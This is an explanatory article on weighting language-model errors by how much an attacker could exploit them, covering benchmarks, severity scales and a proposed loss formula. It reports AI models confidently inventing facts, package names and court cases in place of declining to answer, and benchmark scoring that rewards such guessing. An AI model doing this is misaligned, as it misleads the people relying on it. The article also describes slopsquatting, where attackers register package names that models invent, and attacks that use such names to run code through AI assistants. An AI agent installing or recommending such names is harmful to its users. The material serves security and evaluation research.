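# Scoring model errors by how exploitable they are

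## When a model's mistake gives an attacker an opening

An exploitability-weighted score counts each mistake a language model makes in proportion to the loss an attacker could cause with it. Most evaluations weight every mistake equally, which works well enough when a wrong answer can hurt only the person who asked and anyone they pass it on to, but less well when outsiders can profit from some wrong answers. Published work on hallucination and on software security contains the parts of such a score, but no established benchmark combines them.

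Suppose a coding assistant gives a programmer two wrong answers. First, it says a paper came out in 2019, when the right year is 2021. Later, when the programmer asks for help with an unusual file format, it supplies code that depends on a package that doesn't exist, along with a one-line command to install that package.

If a model wrongly says that a paper was published in 2019, the error may end up in a footnote and mislead a reader or two, and a colleague may correct it. An attacker can't exploit the error, because nobody can change when the paper was published.

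The install command does even less damage at first. The programmer runs it, gets an error message and loses ten minutes. But suppose that a week later a stranger asks the assistant the same question, sees the same package name, and uploads a package under that name. The command now works, and it installs the stranger's code on the machine of everyone who runs it. The assistant's answer hasn't changed by a word, so an evaluation that counts errors would record two in each week.

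### How a name becomes installed software

Programmers build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. They install packages by name from a public service called a registry. PyPI is the registry for Python, and npm is the registry for JavaScript.

Python's standard installer, pip, chooses what to install almost entirely by name. According to its documentation, pip looks up the name the user typed, on PyPI by default, then picks one of the files listed there and downloads it. It also fetches any other packages that file needs. Some packages arrive as source code that pip has to build first, which can mean running a setup script that came with the package. A request, according to pip's *Requirement Specifiers*, is generally a project name with optional limits on the version. The installation fails if PyPI has no project of that name. Otherwise it goes ahead, and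 no step compares the package with what the user had in mind. It is hard to see how one could, since the user supplied only the name.

Almost anyone can publish a package on npm or PyPI. npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages* lists a user account as the condition. Unscoped packages share one global namespace and are identified by name alone, according to npm's *About public packages*, so whoever takes a free name holds it for every npm user. A scoped package's name starts with its owner's name, which keeps strangers from publishing under an existing organisation's name. PyPI also requires a verified email address and two-factor login, according to its *Common questions*. None of these requirements concerns what the code does. When spam flooded PyPI in 2021, the director of the Python Software Foundation said that by the nature of the site anyone could publish there, according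 to Slashdot's *How Spam Flooded the Official Python Software Package Repository PyPI*.

PyPI does refuse the names of Python's own standard modules, names too similar to an existing project's, and names its administrators have prohibited. Its help page gives "requirements.txt" as an example of a prohibited name. Programmers often keep a list of packages in a file of that name, and if they leave one flag out of the install command, pip looks for a package called "requirements.txt" instead of reading the file. The administrators could guard against this common mistake because it was a single mistake and they knew about it.

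Other safeguards work after the upload, but they depend on someone noticing the malicious project. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) describes a button that logged-in users can use to report a project as malware, and thanks outside security researchers for helping to find such projects. PyPI can also quarantine a suspect project, which stops anyone from installing it. When an owner deletes a project, PyPI releases its name to any other user, so an install command that was correct when a model was trained can later install a stranger's package.

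### Who controls the parts of a web address

Models also invent web addresses, but a stranger can take over only some of them. Consider developer.mozilla.org/en-US/docs, the address of MDN, Mozilla's reference pages for web developers. The part before the first slash is the domain name, which gets more specific from right to left. "Org" is the top-level domain. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, designates an organisation to manage each top-level domain, according to MDN's *TLD*. The root domain, mozilla.org, is the part that somebody registers. "Developer" is a subdomain, and everything from the first slash onwards is the path.

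| Part | In the example | Who controls it | If a model invents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root domain | mozilla.org | Whoever currently pays for the right to use it | A stranger can often register it |
| Subdomain | developer | The holder of the root domain | Normally only that holder can create it |
| Path | /en-US/docs | The owner of the web server | Normally only that owner can put a page there |

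Nobody owns a root domain outright. MDN's *What is a Domain Name?* explains that companies called registrars sell the right to use a name for one or more years, and that unused names eventually become available to others. The .com domain has no particular criteria for registration, but only government departments may use .gov, so an invented .gov address is of little use to an ordinary criminal. The domain determines which server receives a request, and according to MDN's *What is a URL?*, the owner of that server manages the rest of the URL, including the path.

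A false root domain, a false subdomain and a false path can all look like the same dead link to the person who clicks, but they are very different to an attacker. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls an invented domain a "phantom domain" if an attacker has registered it or could register it. In Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, only about a tenth of the dead addresses had an invented, unregistered root, so an evaluator who treated every dead link as an opening would considerably overstate the danger.

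The table has exceptions, such as repository addresses on code-hosting sites. These sites put each user's repositories under an account name, so an outsider may be able to claim a false repository address by opening the account named in it. The term "registrable name" therefore covers any false package name, repository or domain that an outsider could register and control.

### Terms for an error and its consequences

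A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or refers to something that does not exist. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) similarly defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". In one example, the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a member of their team, and got three different wrong dates.

The error rate is the share of outputs, or of items within outputs, that are wrong, with each counted once. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI reports an error rate of 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for the older o4-mini. The older model had slightly more right answers, 24% against 22%, but it made far more errors because it almost never declined to answer, while the newer one declined about half the time. Evaluators should know about this difference, but both error rates would be the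 same if the wrong answers were about something more dangerous.

Severity is how much harm an error does if it takes effect. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs. Exploitability is how much an adversary can gain, or make others lose, by acting on the error.

These quantities are often correlated, but measuring one is not enough to infer the others. In the birthday example, the error rate was high but the severity was low, because the chatbot was wrong all three times and apparently harmed no one.

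Fabricated court rulings are severe errors, but they give an outsider little to exploit. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports on a New York lawyer whose false citations also led to case-terminating sanctions. In New Mexico, a lawyer appealing the murder conviction of a client sentenced to life filed a brief with invented witnesses and police testimony. The state's supreme court fined the lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder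 conviction appeal*.

An attacker who learns that a chatbot keeps citing the same nonexistent court case cannot add that case to the court's records. The error is still slightly exploitable, because an opponent in a lawsuit can benefit from exposing the fake citation. But the opponent has to wait for the other side to file it, and the benefit is limited to that lawsuit.

A slightly wrong package name, by contrast, is a small error that an attacker may be able to exploit. Suppose the assistant drops one word from the name of a well-known package. A fact-checker would call the mistake trivial, and a human colleague would know which package the assistant meant, but the installer looks for the exact name it is given. If no one holds the shortened name and the registry allows it, an attacker can register it and do as much as with a name the model invented. PyPI's rule against confusingly similar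 names will block some of these near misses, so a smaller slip may be safer.

Two model errors can be equally severe but differ in likelihood. Suppose a model invents two package names, both available to register, that an attacker could use to deliver the same malicious code. The model gave one name once, in reply to an odd request, and gives the other to nearly everyone who asks a common question. Each person who installs either package would suffer the same harm, but more people would install the second.

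### Slopsquatting and typosquatting

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that language models invent, so that people who follow the model's suggestion install the attacker's package. AI agents, which carry out steps themselves, can also run the install command. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks* (2025).

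The word "slopsquatting" comes from an April 2025 conversation between Andrew Nesbitt, a software developer, and Seth Larson, a developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing the logs in which registries record requests for packages that do not exist. Those logs could reveal which invented names developers were trying to install, and so which ones an attacker would most want. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) gives this account, and the early coverage agrees with it. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) credited Larson with the word on 8 April, and four days later the blogger Simon Willison quoted Nesbitt's post, which called the practice "the AI brother of typosquatting". Nesbitt credits Bar Lanyado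 of the company Lasso Security with documenting the attack in 2023, before it had this name.

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a misspelled name and relies on someone who knows the right name to mistype it. With slopsquatting, the person types or pastes exactly what the assistant supplied, so rereading the command does not reveal the mistake.

Typists make many different mistakes, and usually none at all, but a model can give the same false name to everyone who asks a similar question, so an attacker who registers that name may reach all of them. Defences built for typing errors also fit this problem poorly. Gooding reports that only 13% of the invented names in *We Have a Package for You!*, the main study of the subject, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, were simple one-character typos, so a rule against near-copies of real names probably lets most of the others through.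 The danger also extends beyond programmers who copy commands by hand. Kovacs (2026), in *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports a demonstration in which researchers used invented names against popular AI assistants to run their own code remotely.

### Five questions about an error

A false name is useful to an attacker only if several conditions hold at once, and the evidence for each comes from a different source. An evaluator therefore has to ask five questions about an error. These questions are a working list, not a published standard.

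1. Can an outsider claim it? For the wrong year and the fabricated ruling the answer is no. For a package name or a domain it depends on the registry's rules and on who holds the name already, and it can change overnight.

2. Does it recur? The attacker has to register the name first and then wait. A name that a model produces once and never again is a poor investment.

3. Does anyone act on it? Holding the name achieves nothing until a person or an agent runs the command or opens the link. The registries' logs of failed requests would be excellent evidence, but Nesbitt has heard people describe them as "toxic waste", because the list that could warn a registry would also show an attacker what to register.

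4. How bad is the result? Malicious code on a programmer's work machine may reach passwords and company systems. A false link that leads to a page of advertisements mostly wastes time.

5. Will anyone attack? A name can be free, recur daily and sit in commands that people really run, and still go unclaimed for years because criminals have easier ways to make money or because none of them has looked.

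## What hallucination benchmarks count and what severity grades add

A factuality benchmark scores answers in two steps. A grader, usually another language model, sorts each answer into a category such as "correct" or "incorrect", and a scoring rule then assigns points to each category. Most of the debate about these benchmarks has been over how many points a wrong answer should lose. Any attempt to weight errors by exploitability has to start from the existing scoring rules.

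### Three grades and an F-score

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods, and graders mark each answer as truthful or not. Declining to answer counts as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by declining every question. The benchmark therefore also measures how many answers are informative. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models now do so well on TruthfulQA that it no longer separates the strongest ones.

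*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a harder test of 4,326 short questions with one undisputed answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. If a question asks for a footballer, a response that names both the right player and a wrong one is incorrect, even if it hedges.

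Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions attempted. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* the share attempted, the F-score is 2*c*/(1 + *a*). Declining to answer keeps *a* down, so the score gives some credit for restraint, but not much. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 38% therefore gains on average from guesses with only a 20% chance of being right.

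Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and describe a rule without this problem. A correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. Their results for two models of the time show how much the choice of scoring rule matters.

| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.2 | 28.9 |
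| Incorrect | 60.8 | 36.1 |
| Not attempted | 1.0 | 35.0 |
| F-score | 38.4 | 35.0 |
| Points if *p* = 1 | −22.6 | −7.2 |
| Points if *p* = 9 | −509.0 | −296.0 |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly, but it also guessed at nearly all the rest. Its accuracy and F-score are higher, but its overall score is lower once the penalty for a wrong answer, *p*, exceeds about 0.38 of a point. Wei and colleagues concede that any value of *p* is somewhat arbitrary. At *p* = 9, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero, and none of the models they tested did.

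The three grades are still in use. Haas and colleagues kept them for SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned 1,000-question version of SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates, corrected the answer key and rebalanced the topics. In the original set, 119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on how models store information, uses the same three labels and counts answers too vague to make a factual claim as "not attempted". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test built from questions that many users ask and that Wikipedia can answer.

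### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that the way most benchmarks are scored helps explain why models still hallucinate. Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns the statistics of a large body of text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. But developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

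When a benchmark gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can't lower a score. Someone who guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while someone who says "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that never hallucinates and always says when it is unsure. An otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure would score higher. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

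They propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At confidence *q*, the expected score from answering is *q* − (1 − *q*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a mistake loses three points. The expected score from answering is then 0.2 at 80% confidence, so the model should answer, but −0.2 at 70%, so it should decline.

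Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that test designers had used penalties before. They add that designers should tell the model the penalty, and that penalties belong in the mainstream benchmarks developers compete on, because one more specialised hallucination test would not change what developers optimise for. Their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same proposal under the name "open rubric" evaluations.

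### AA-Omniscience and the price of a wrong answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark with a penalty for wrong answers. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The prompt warns the model that declining is better than answering wrongly. A grading model then sorts the answers into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*), and the main score is

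100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A wrong answer thus cancels a right one, which changed the ranking considerably. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but it answered 81% of the remaining questions incorrectly. That is about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, so it scored roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8, despite an accuracy of only 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

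The 81% figure is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which leaves out the questions the model got right. The error rate divides by all the questions, so a model that answers nearly all of them correctly can have a low error rate and a high hallucination rate.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 67, on the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Models have improved a lot in a year, but which one looks most reliable still depends on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model didn't get right.

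### The same price for every error

A penalty sets how much worse a wrong answer scores than a declined one, but it treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose two coding assistants each answer 100 questions, getting 70 right and 20 wrong and declining the other 10. All of the first assistant's mistakes are wrong release dates, while the second's include five false package names that anyone could register. With a penalty of *p* per wrong answer, both assistants score 70 − 20*p*, whatever the value of *p*. An evaluator who raises *p* to discourage false package names also discourages guesses about release dates.

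Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish between errors of different magnitudes, and that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm. They reject that ideal as impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They are probably right about general benchmarks. An evaluator who cares about one kind of harm has an easier job, since they can check, for example, whether a false package name is free to register.

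A benchmark can vary the penalty for a hallucination by question. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this in UniHall, a benchmark of 2,170 questions about images, each with a risk level from 1 to 5. The risk-aware score is the average of the hallucination scores on each question, weighted by risk level. If a model hallucinates on a question of risk 5 but not on one of risk 1, its score for the two questions is 5/6, whereas an unweighted average would give 1/2.

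This is simple and easy to reproduce, but the weight is fixed before the model answers. In programming, every question about an unusual file format would carry the same weight regardless of the answer. A model that recommends a real, well-maintained package that can't read the format would lose as many points as a model that invents a package name that an attacker could register. To distinguish these errors, the grader has to base the weight on the answer.

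### ERRORQUAKE and the severity slope

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) grades each answer for severity from 0 to 4, in half-point steps. A correct answer gets 0. A wrong middle name gets about 1, and the wrong year for a major event about 2. An answer whose central claim is wrong gets 3. A grade of 4 is for large fabrications that the model presents without any sign of doubt, such as an invented statute or court case.

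Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A language model wrote the questions, which cover eight fields, including law, biology and finance, at five levels of difficulty. Two AI judges scored each answer, and no model judged its own answers. If the two scores were within a point of each other, the final grade was their average. Otherwise, a third judge scored the answer and the final grade was the median.

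To summarise a model's grades, Wang borrows a law from the study of earthquakes. Small earthquakes are common and large ones rare, and the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude *m* falls by a roughly constant factor with each unit of *m*. For model errors the law reads

log₁₀ *N*(severity ≥ *m*) = *a* − *bm*.

The slope *b* measures how quickly the number of errors falls as severity rises. With a slope of 1, a tenth of the errors that reach severity 2 also reach severity 3, while with a slope of 0.655, between a fifth and a quarter do. A low slope therefore means that a larger share of the model's errors are severe. The slope does not measure how many errors the model makes, so it is reported next to the error rate.

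The main result is that models with similar error rates can differ in their slope *b*. In 85 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 models, the error rates are within five percentage points of each other but the 95% confidence intervals for *b* don't overlap. Wang's leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both have an error rate of 58.6% but have slopes of 0.655 and 1.122.

That example is much weaker than it looks, because the two slopes cover different parts of the severity scale. Wang lets the fitting procedure choose where each model's slope starts, and in the full results it starts at 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and at 2.5 for Ministral-14B. Each model produces about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions. Ministral-14B, which supposedly has the milder profile, produces more errors of severity 2 or more, about 100,000 per million questions against 69,000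 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The figure of 85 pairs also depends on human scoring that Wang barely describes. With the AI judges alone, it falls to 31. *ERRORQUAKE* refers to human-consensus scores for 186,521 answers, but the rating study it describes in detail had three raters and 519 answers, about 35 for each of 15 models. The reliability of the three raters' average was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, which shows that people can use the scale. But 35 answers per model are too few to fit each model's slope with any precision. The safer number is 31 until the larger scoring effort is documented.

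The AI judges agreed poorly. A single judge's reliability was 0.374, and averaging two judges raised it only to 0.545. They were also too harsh. A human rater who checked 340 answers that judges had graded 2.0 would have given a third of them 0 or 0.5. Some of these answers were correct but wordy, and some had only rounded a number differently from the answer key.

Wang fixed several tests in advance and, to the paper's credit, reports the failures along with the successes. One test merged the nine grades into seven or five. If the slope measured something robust, the ranking of the models should have stayed about the same. Wang required a rank correlation above 0.85 with the original ranking, but the correlation was 0.43 with seven grades and 0.16 with five. Wang concludes that users must keep the full scale. A less generous reading is that the ranking depends on distinctions too fine for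 the judges, since even a human rater in a pilot study could reliably distinguish only six of the nine grades.

Wang's claim about model size is more sensitive to the cutoff. Among the 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, larger models had lower slopes (a correlation of −0.56), which Wang takes to mean that they make proportionally more catastrophic errors. But the correlation becomes +0.84 when the cutoff is 1.5 for every model, and +0.79 when it is 0.5. Wang attributes the reversal to larger models having fewer moderate errors relative to small slips, and more extreme errors relative to severe ones. That may be so, but two defensible ways of setting the cutoff still give developers opposite answers about whether a larger model is safer.

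The evidence that equal error rates can hide unequal harm does not depend on the slope. Wang also directly compared the number of errors of severity 3 or more and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. Across all the models, these counts vary about twentyfold. Gemma-3-4B had an error rate of 39% and produced about 63,000 such errors per million questions, while Llama-4-Maverick had an error rate of 55% and produced about 3,000. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because the AI judges were overly harsh and the second judge often failed to return a score for small models such as Gemma-3-4B. Still, a count of errors above a stated threshold is easier to explain and harder to distort than a fitted slope, so it is probably the better measure for evaluators to adopt from *ERRORQUAKE*.

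### Severity in law, medicine, translation and speech

Benchmarks in specialised fields mostly use fewer severity grades and tie them to a consequence. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, agents write memos and other documents from a case file. One AI judge lists possible hallucinations, and another tries to dismiss each one and regrades the rest as material or minor. A single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero, while minor ones appear in the results but don't lower it. The check covers only claims about the case file, so it doesn't cover invented precedents like those that got lawyers sanctioned in *Mata v. Avianca*.

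In medicine, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians review AI-written notes of consultations. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. Severity grading has a longer history in translation. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a reviewer marks each error with a type and a severity, and the score is a weighted sum. A common choice is one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Because the weights are explicit, anyone who disagrees with them can recalculate the score.

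Speech recognition systems hallucinate too, by transcribing words that nobody spoke. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) collected examples from seven systems on 3,611 recordings of company earnings calls. Human annotators marked the hallucinations, and GPT-4o mini graded them as minor, moderate or severe. Severe hallucinations, which contradict or change the meaning of what the speaker said, made up more than a quarter of the total even in systems that mainly inserted harmless words. The paper reports high agreement on the grades between five runs of GPT-4o mini, which shows that the model is consistent but not whether a person would grade the same way.

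*HALAS* also found that, on average, a system's ten most frequent phrases accounted for 55% of its hallucinations, and that thirteen of the frequent phrases, including "thank you" and "okay", were common to all seven systems. This predictability would matter a great deal if the errors were package names, because an attacker could register those names in advance. An attacker gains nothing by predicting that a transcript will wrongly include "thank you".

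### A severe error can be useless to an attacker

All these grades measure what happens to someone who believes the answer. Wang's rubric grades whether a reader would be misled, and the clinicians judged whether a patient's treatment might change. Neither accounts for a third person who acts after the model has answered. Applying Wang's rubric to the errors from the previous section shows how much severity and exploitability can differ.

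| Error | Severity on Wang's scale | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year off by two | About 1 | None |
| Invented court ruling | 4 | Very little |
| Real package name with one word missing | About 1 | High, if the name is free |
| Invented package name | 3.5 to 4 | High, if the name is free |

Exploitability depends on information outside the answer, so a finer scale or better judges would not capture it. A judge can see that a package name is wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. But someone has to query the registry to find out whether a stranger could register that name, and the result may be different next week. Benchmark designers deliberately avoid facts that change like this. Wei and colleagues required answers that would not change over time, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* likewise restricts its factual questions to stable or dated facts. These rules make sense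 for a test meant to give the same result next year, but they exclude most of what an attacker wants to know.

The choice of questions has the same effect. About 82% of the answers in SimpleQA are dates, people, numbers or places, so a model that fails the test completely might never produce a name an attacker would want to register. Most benchmarks also score one answer per question, whereas an attacker needs an error that recurs. Wei and colleagues did ask models the same question 100 times, but to test whether the answers a model repeats most are more often correct. They generally are, but we can learn little from this result about the false answers that recur.

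Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring what an adversary could do. One of them, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, weights flaws in AI-written programs by their CVSS score, a standard severity rating for security flaws, and by the number of models that produce them. On that weighting, 11 of the 17 kinds of flaw account for about 80% of the total exposure. This is close to an exploitability-weighted score, but it covers insecure code, which a model can write without stating anything false.

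*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) identifies 104 universal names, meaning false package names that all five tested models produced. The paper includes a review by the security company Socket of whether an attacker could use 18 such names from npm. Socket judged six unusable because four were in a scope that belongs to an existing organisation, one was already a published package, and npm was holding the last as a security placeholder. An ordinary benchmark would have counted all 18 as equal errors. Socket's review only sorts them into usable and unusable, and does not estimate how much an attacker could gain from each of the remaining twelve.

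## Choosing the quantity: average cost or loss to an attacker

An evaluator who weights errors has to decide whether the weighted total should measure the average cost of a model's errors in ordinary use or the loss an attacker could cause by choosing a few of those errors and preparing for them. The choice matters because the two quantities can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### Average cost

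Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with mistakes of unequal cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a cost matrix, a table in which *C*(*i*, *j*) is the cost of predicting *i* when the truth is *j*. If *P*(*j* | *x*) is the probability that *j* is the truth for example *x*, the expected cost of predicting *i* is

Σⱼ *P*(*j* | *x*) *C*(*i*, *j*).

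The best prediction is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if another is more likely to be right. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 transaction if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $10 transaction only if the chance is above about 40%.

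The same idea gives a simple score for a language model, the sum of each error's probability times its cost. This score predicts the cost of future use only if the rates and costs of errors stay the same. Elkan shows how to correct the probabilities for one kind of change, a shift in how common each class is, such as a rise in fraud. But the correction assumes that fraudulent transactions look the same as before, and a fraudster who learns what the bank refuses will try something else.

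### When an adversary adapts

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) measured how much an adaptive opponent can change a spam filter's results. It treats filtering as a game in which both sides have payoffs. The spammer gains something for each message that gets through and loses something for each change made to disguise it. In one experiment, a successful message earned the spammer 20 points and each added word subtracted one, so the spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words without a net loss.

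The test set had 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages, but that count is correct only for spam that nobody had tailored to the filter. Once the spammer adapted, the same filter missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93.

A spammer changes the filter's input, whereas someone who registers a false package name changes only what happens to people who follow the model's answers. An average-cost score computed before the attack would therefore give the name a cost close to zero. To get a useful score, the evaluator has to work out in advance which names an attacker would choose.

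### The loss formula

The formula used from here on is a construction for this reference, not a published metric. It needs four quantities for each false name *e*:

- *p*(*e*) is the probability that a query produces the name.
- *r*(*e*) is 1 if an outsider could register the name and 0 otherwise.
- *a*(*e*) is the chance that a person or agent who receives the name acts on it.
- *h*(*e*) is the harm if they do.

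The attacker's budget, *k*, is the number of false names the attacker can afford to register. The loss is the largest total the attacker can reach with *k* names:

*L*(*k*) = max over sets *S* of at most *k* names of Σ *p*(*e*) *r*(*e*) *a*(*e*) *h*(*e*), summed over the names *e* in *S*.

This is easy to calculate once the four quantities are known. The evaluator multiplies them for each name and adds up the *k* largest products. The sum is the expected harm per query if an attack takes place. It excludes the chance that anyone attacks, which is the last of the five questions about an error.

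The formula rests on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that all names cost the same, although a package name may need only a free account while a domain costs money every year. An evaluator who mixes the two could replace *k* with a sum of money. The second is that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. A thief wants profit, and might skip a name that would do great damage but bring in little money. *L*(*k*) is therefore an upper limit on the harm from *k* names, rather than a forecast of what a particular criminal would do.

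Suppose model A gives a false name in 5% of queries, spread evenly over 50,000 names, and model B does so in only 1% of queries, but always with the same name. If all the names can be registered and the other factors are equal, we need only compare the share of queries an attacker can reach.

| Attacker's budget *k* | Queries exposed, Model A | Queries exposed, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
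| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |

Model B's error rate is a fifth of Model A's, but an attacker who registers a single name can reach 10,000 times as many of Model B's queries as of Model A's. Model A becomes more dangerous only if the attacker can register more than 10,000 names.

In the last row the attacker has registered every false name, and the ratio between the models equals the ratio of their error rates. So an evaluator who averages over all the false names, counting the harm each would do if an attacker registered it, is implicitly assuming an attacker with an unlimited budget.

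### A precedent from password research

Password researchers faced a similar choice. In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau analysed the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users and argued against the averages used in earlier work. One of these is guesswork, the expected number of guesses an attacker needs if they try passwords from the most to the least common and never give up. In a leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming site RockYou, just over twenty users seemed to have chosen long random strings. Those accounts alone raise the site's average to at least 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, but a real attacker would skip them and break into the easy ones.

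Bonneau therefore recommends measures that let the attacker stop early. The simplest, which Bonneau credits to Boztaş, is the β-success-rate, the attacker's chance of breaking into an account with β guesses. It equals the sum of the probabilities of the β most common passwords. If all false names are registrable, equally harmful and equally likely to be acted on, *L*(*k*) is the same sum with names in place of passwords, multiplied by a constant.

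The Yahoo results depended heavily on the attacker, so a single figure would not describe the passwords well. Against someone guessing online, where a site permits few attempts, the passwords were about as secure as a random choice from fewer than a thousand options. Against someone with a stolen password file and plenty of time, they were about as secure as a random choice from a million.

In *Skills That Don't Exist*, a study of AI agents, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to false names. They asked models to recommend skills, which are small bundles of instructions that agents download from open registries to learn a task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 25 most common false names made up 63% of all its false recommendations, and the 50 most common made up 96%. Across seven models and agents combined, 500 names covered 57%. The researchers used 500 prompts and ran each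 ten times. Real users ask far more than 500 different questions, so the same number of names would probably cover a smaller share in practice.

### Exploitability in games

The word "exploitability" has an exact meaning in game theory, and *L*(*k*) borrows from it. A best response is the strategy that does best against one particular opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the game value *v*\* is the result a player can guarantee with perfect play. Following the definition in Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, the weakness of a strategy π is

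δ(π) = *v*\* − *v*(π, *b*(π)),

where *b*(π) is the best response to π and *v*(π, *b*(π)) is what π earns against it. Exploitability is the average of this quantity over the players.

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, perfect play has a value of zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who chooses at random, this player breaks even on average. Against one who always plays paper, they lose half the rounds and win a quarter, so they lose an average of a quarter of a point per round. This is the most any opponent can take from them on average, but a tournament against random players would not measure it.

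Tournaments between poker programs had the same problem. The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished less than 0.024 big blinds per hand apart (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet). In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) built an opponent that looks only one move ahead but can consult the program's strategy. They tested two of the three programs, along with older entrants, and each lost several big blinds per hand to this opponent, more than the 0.75 that a player would lose by folding every hand.

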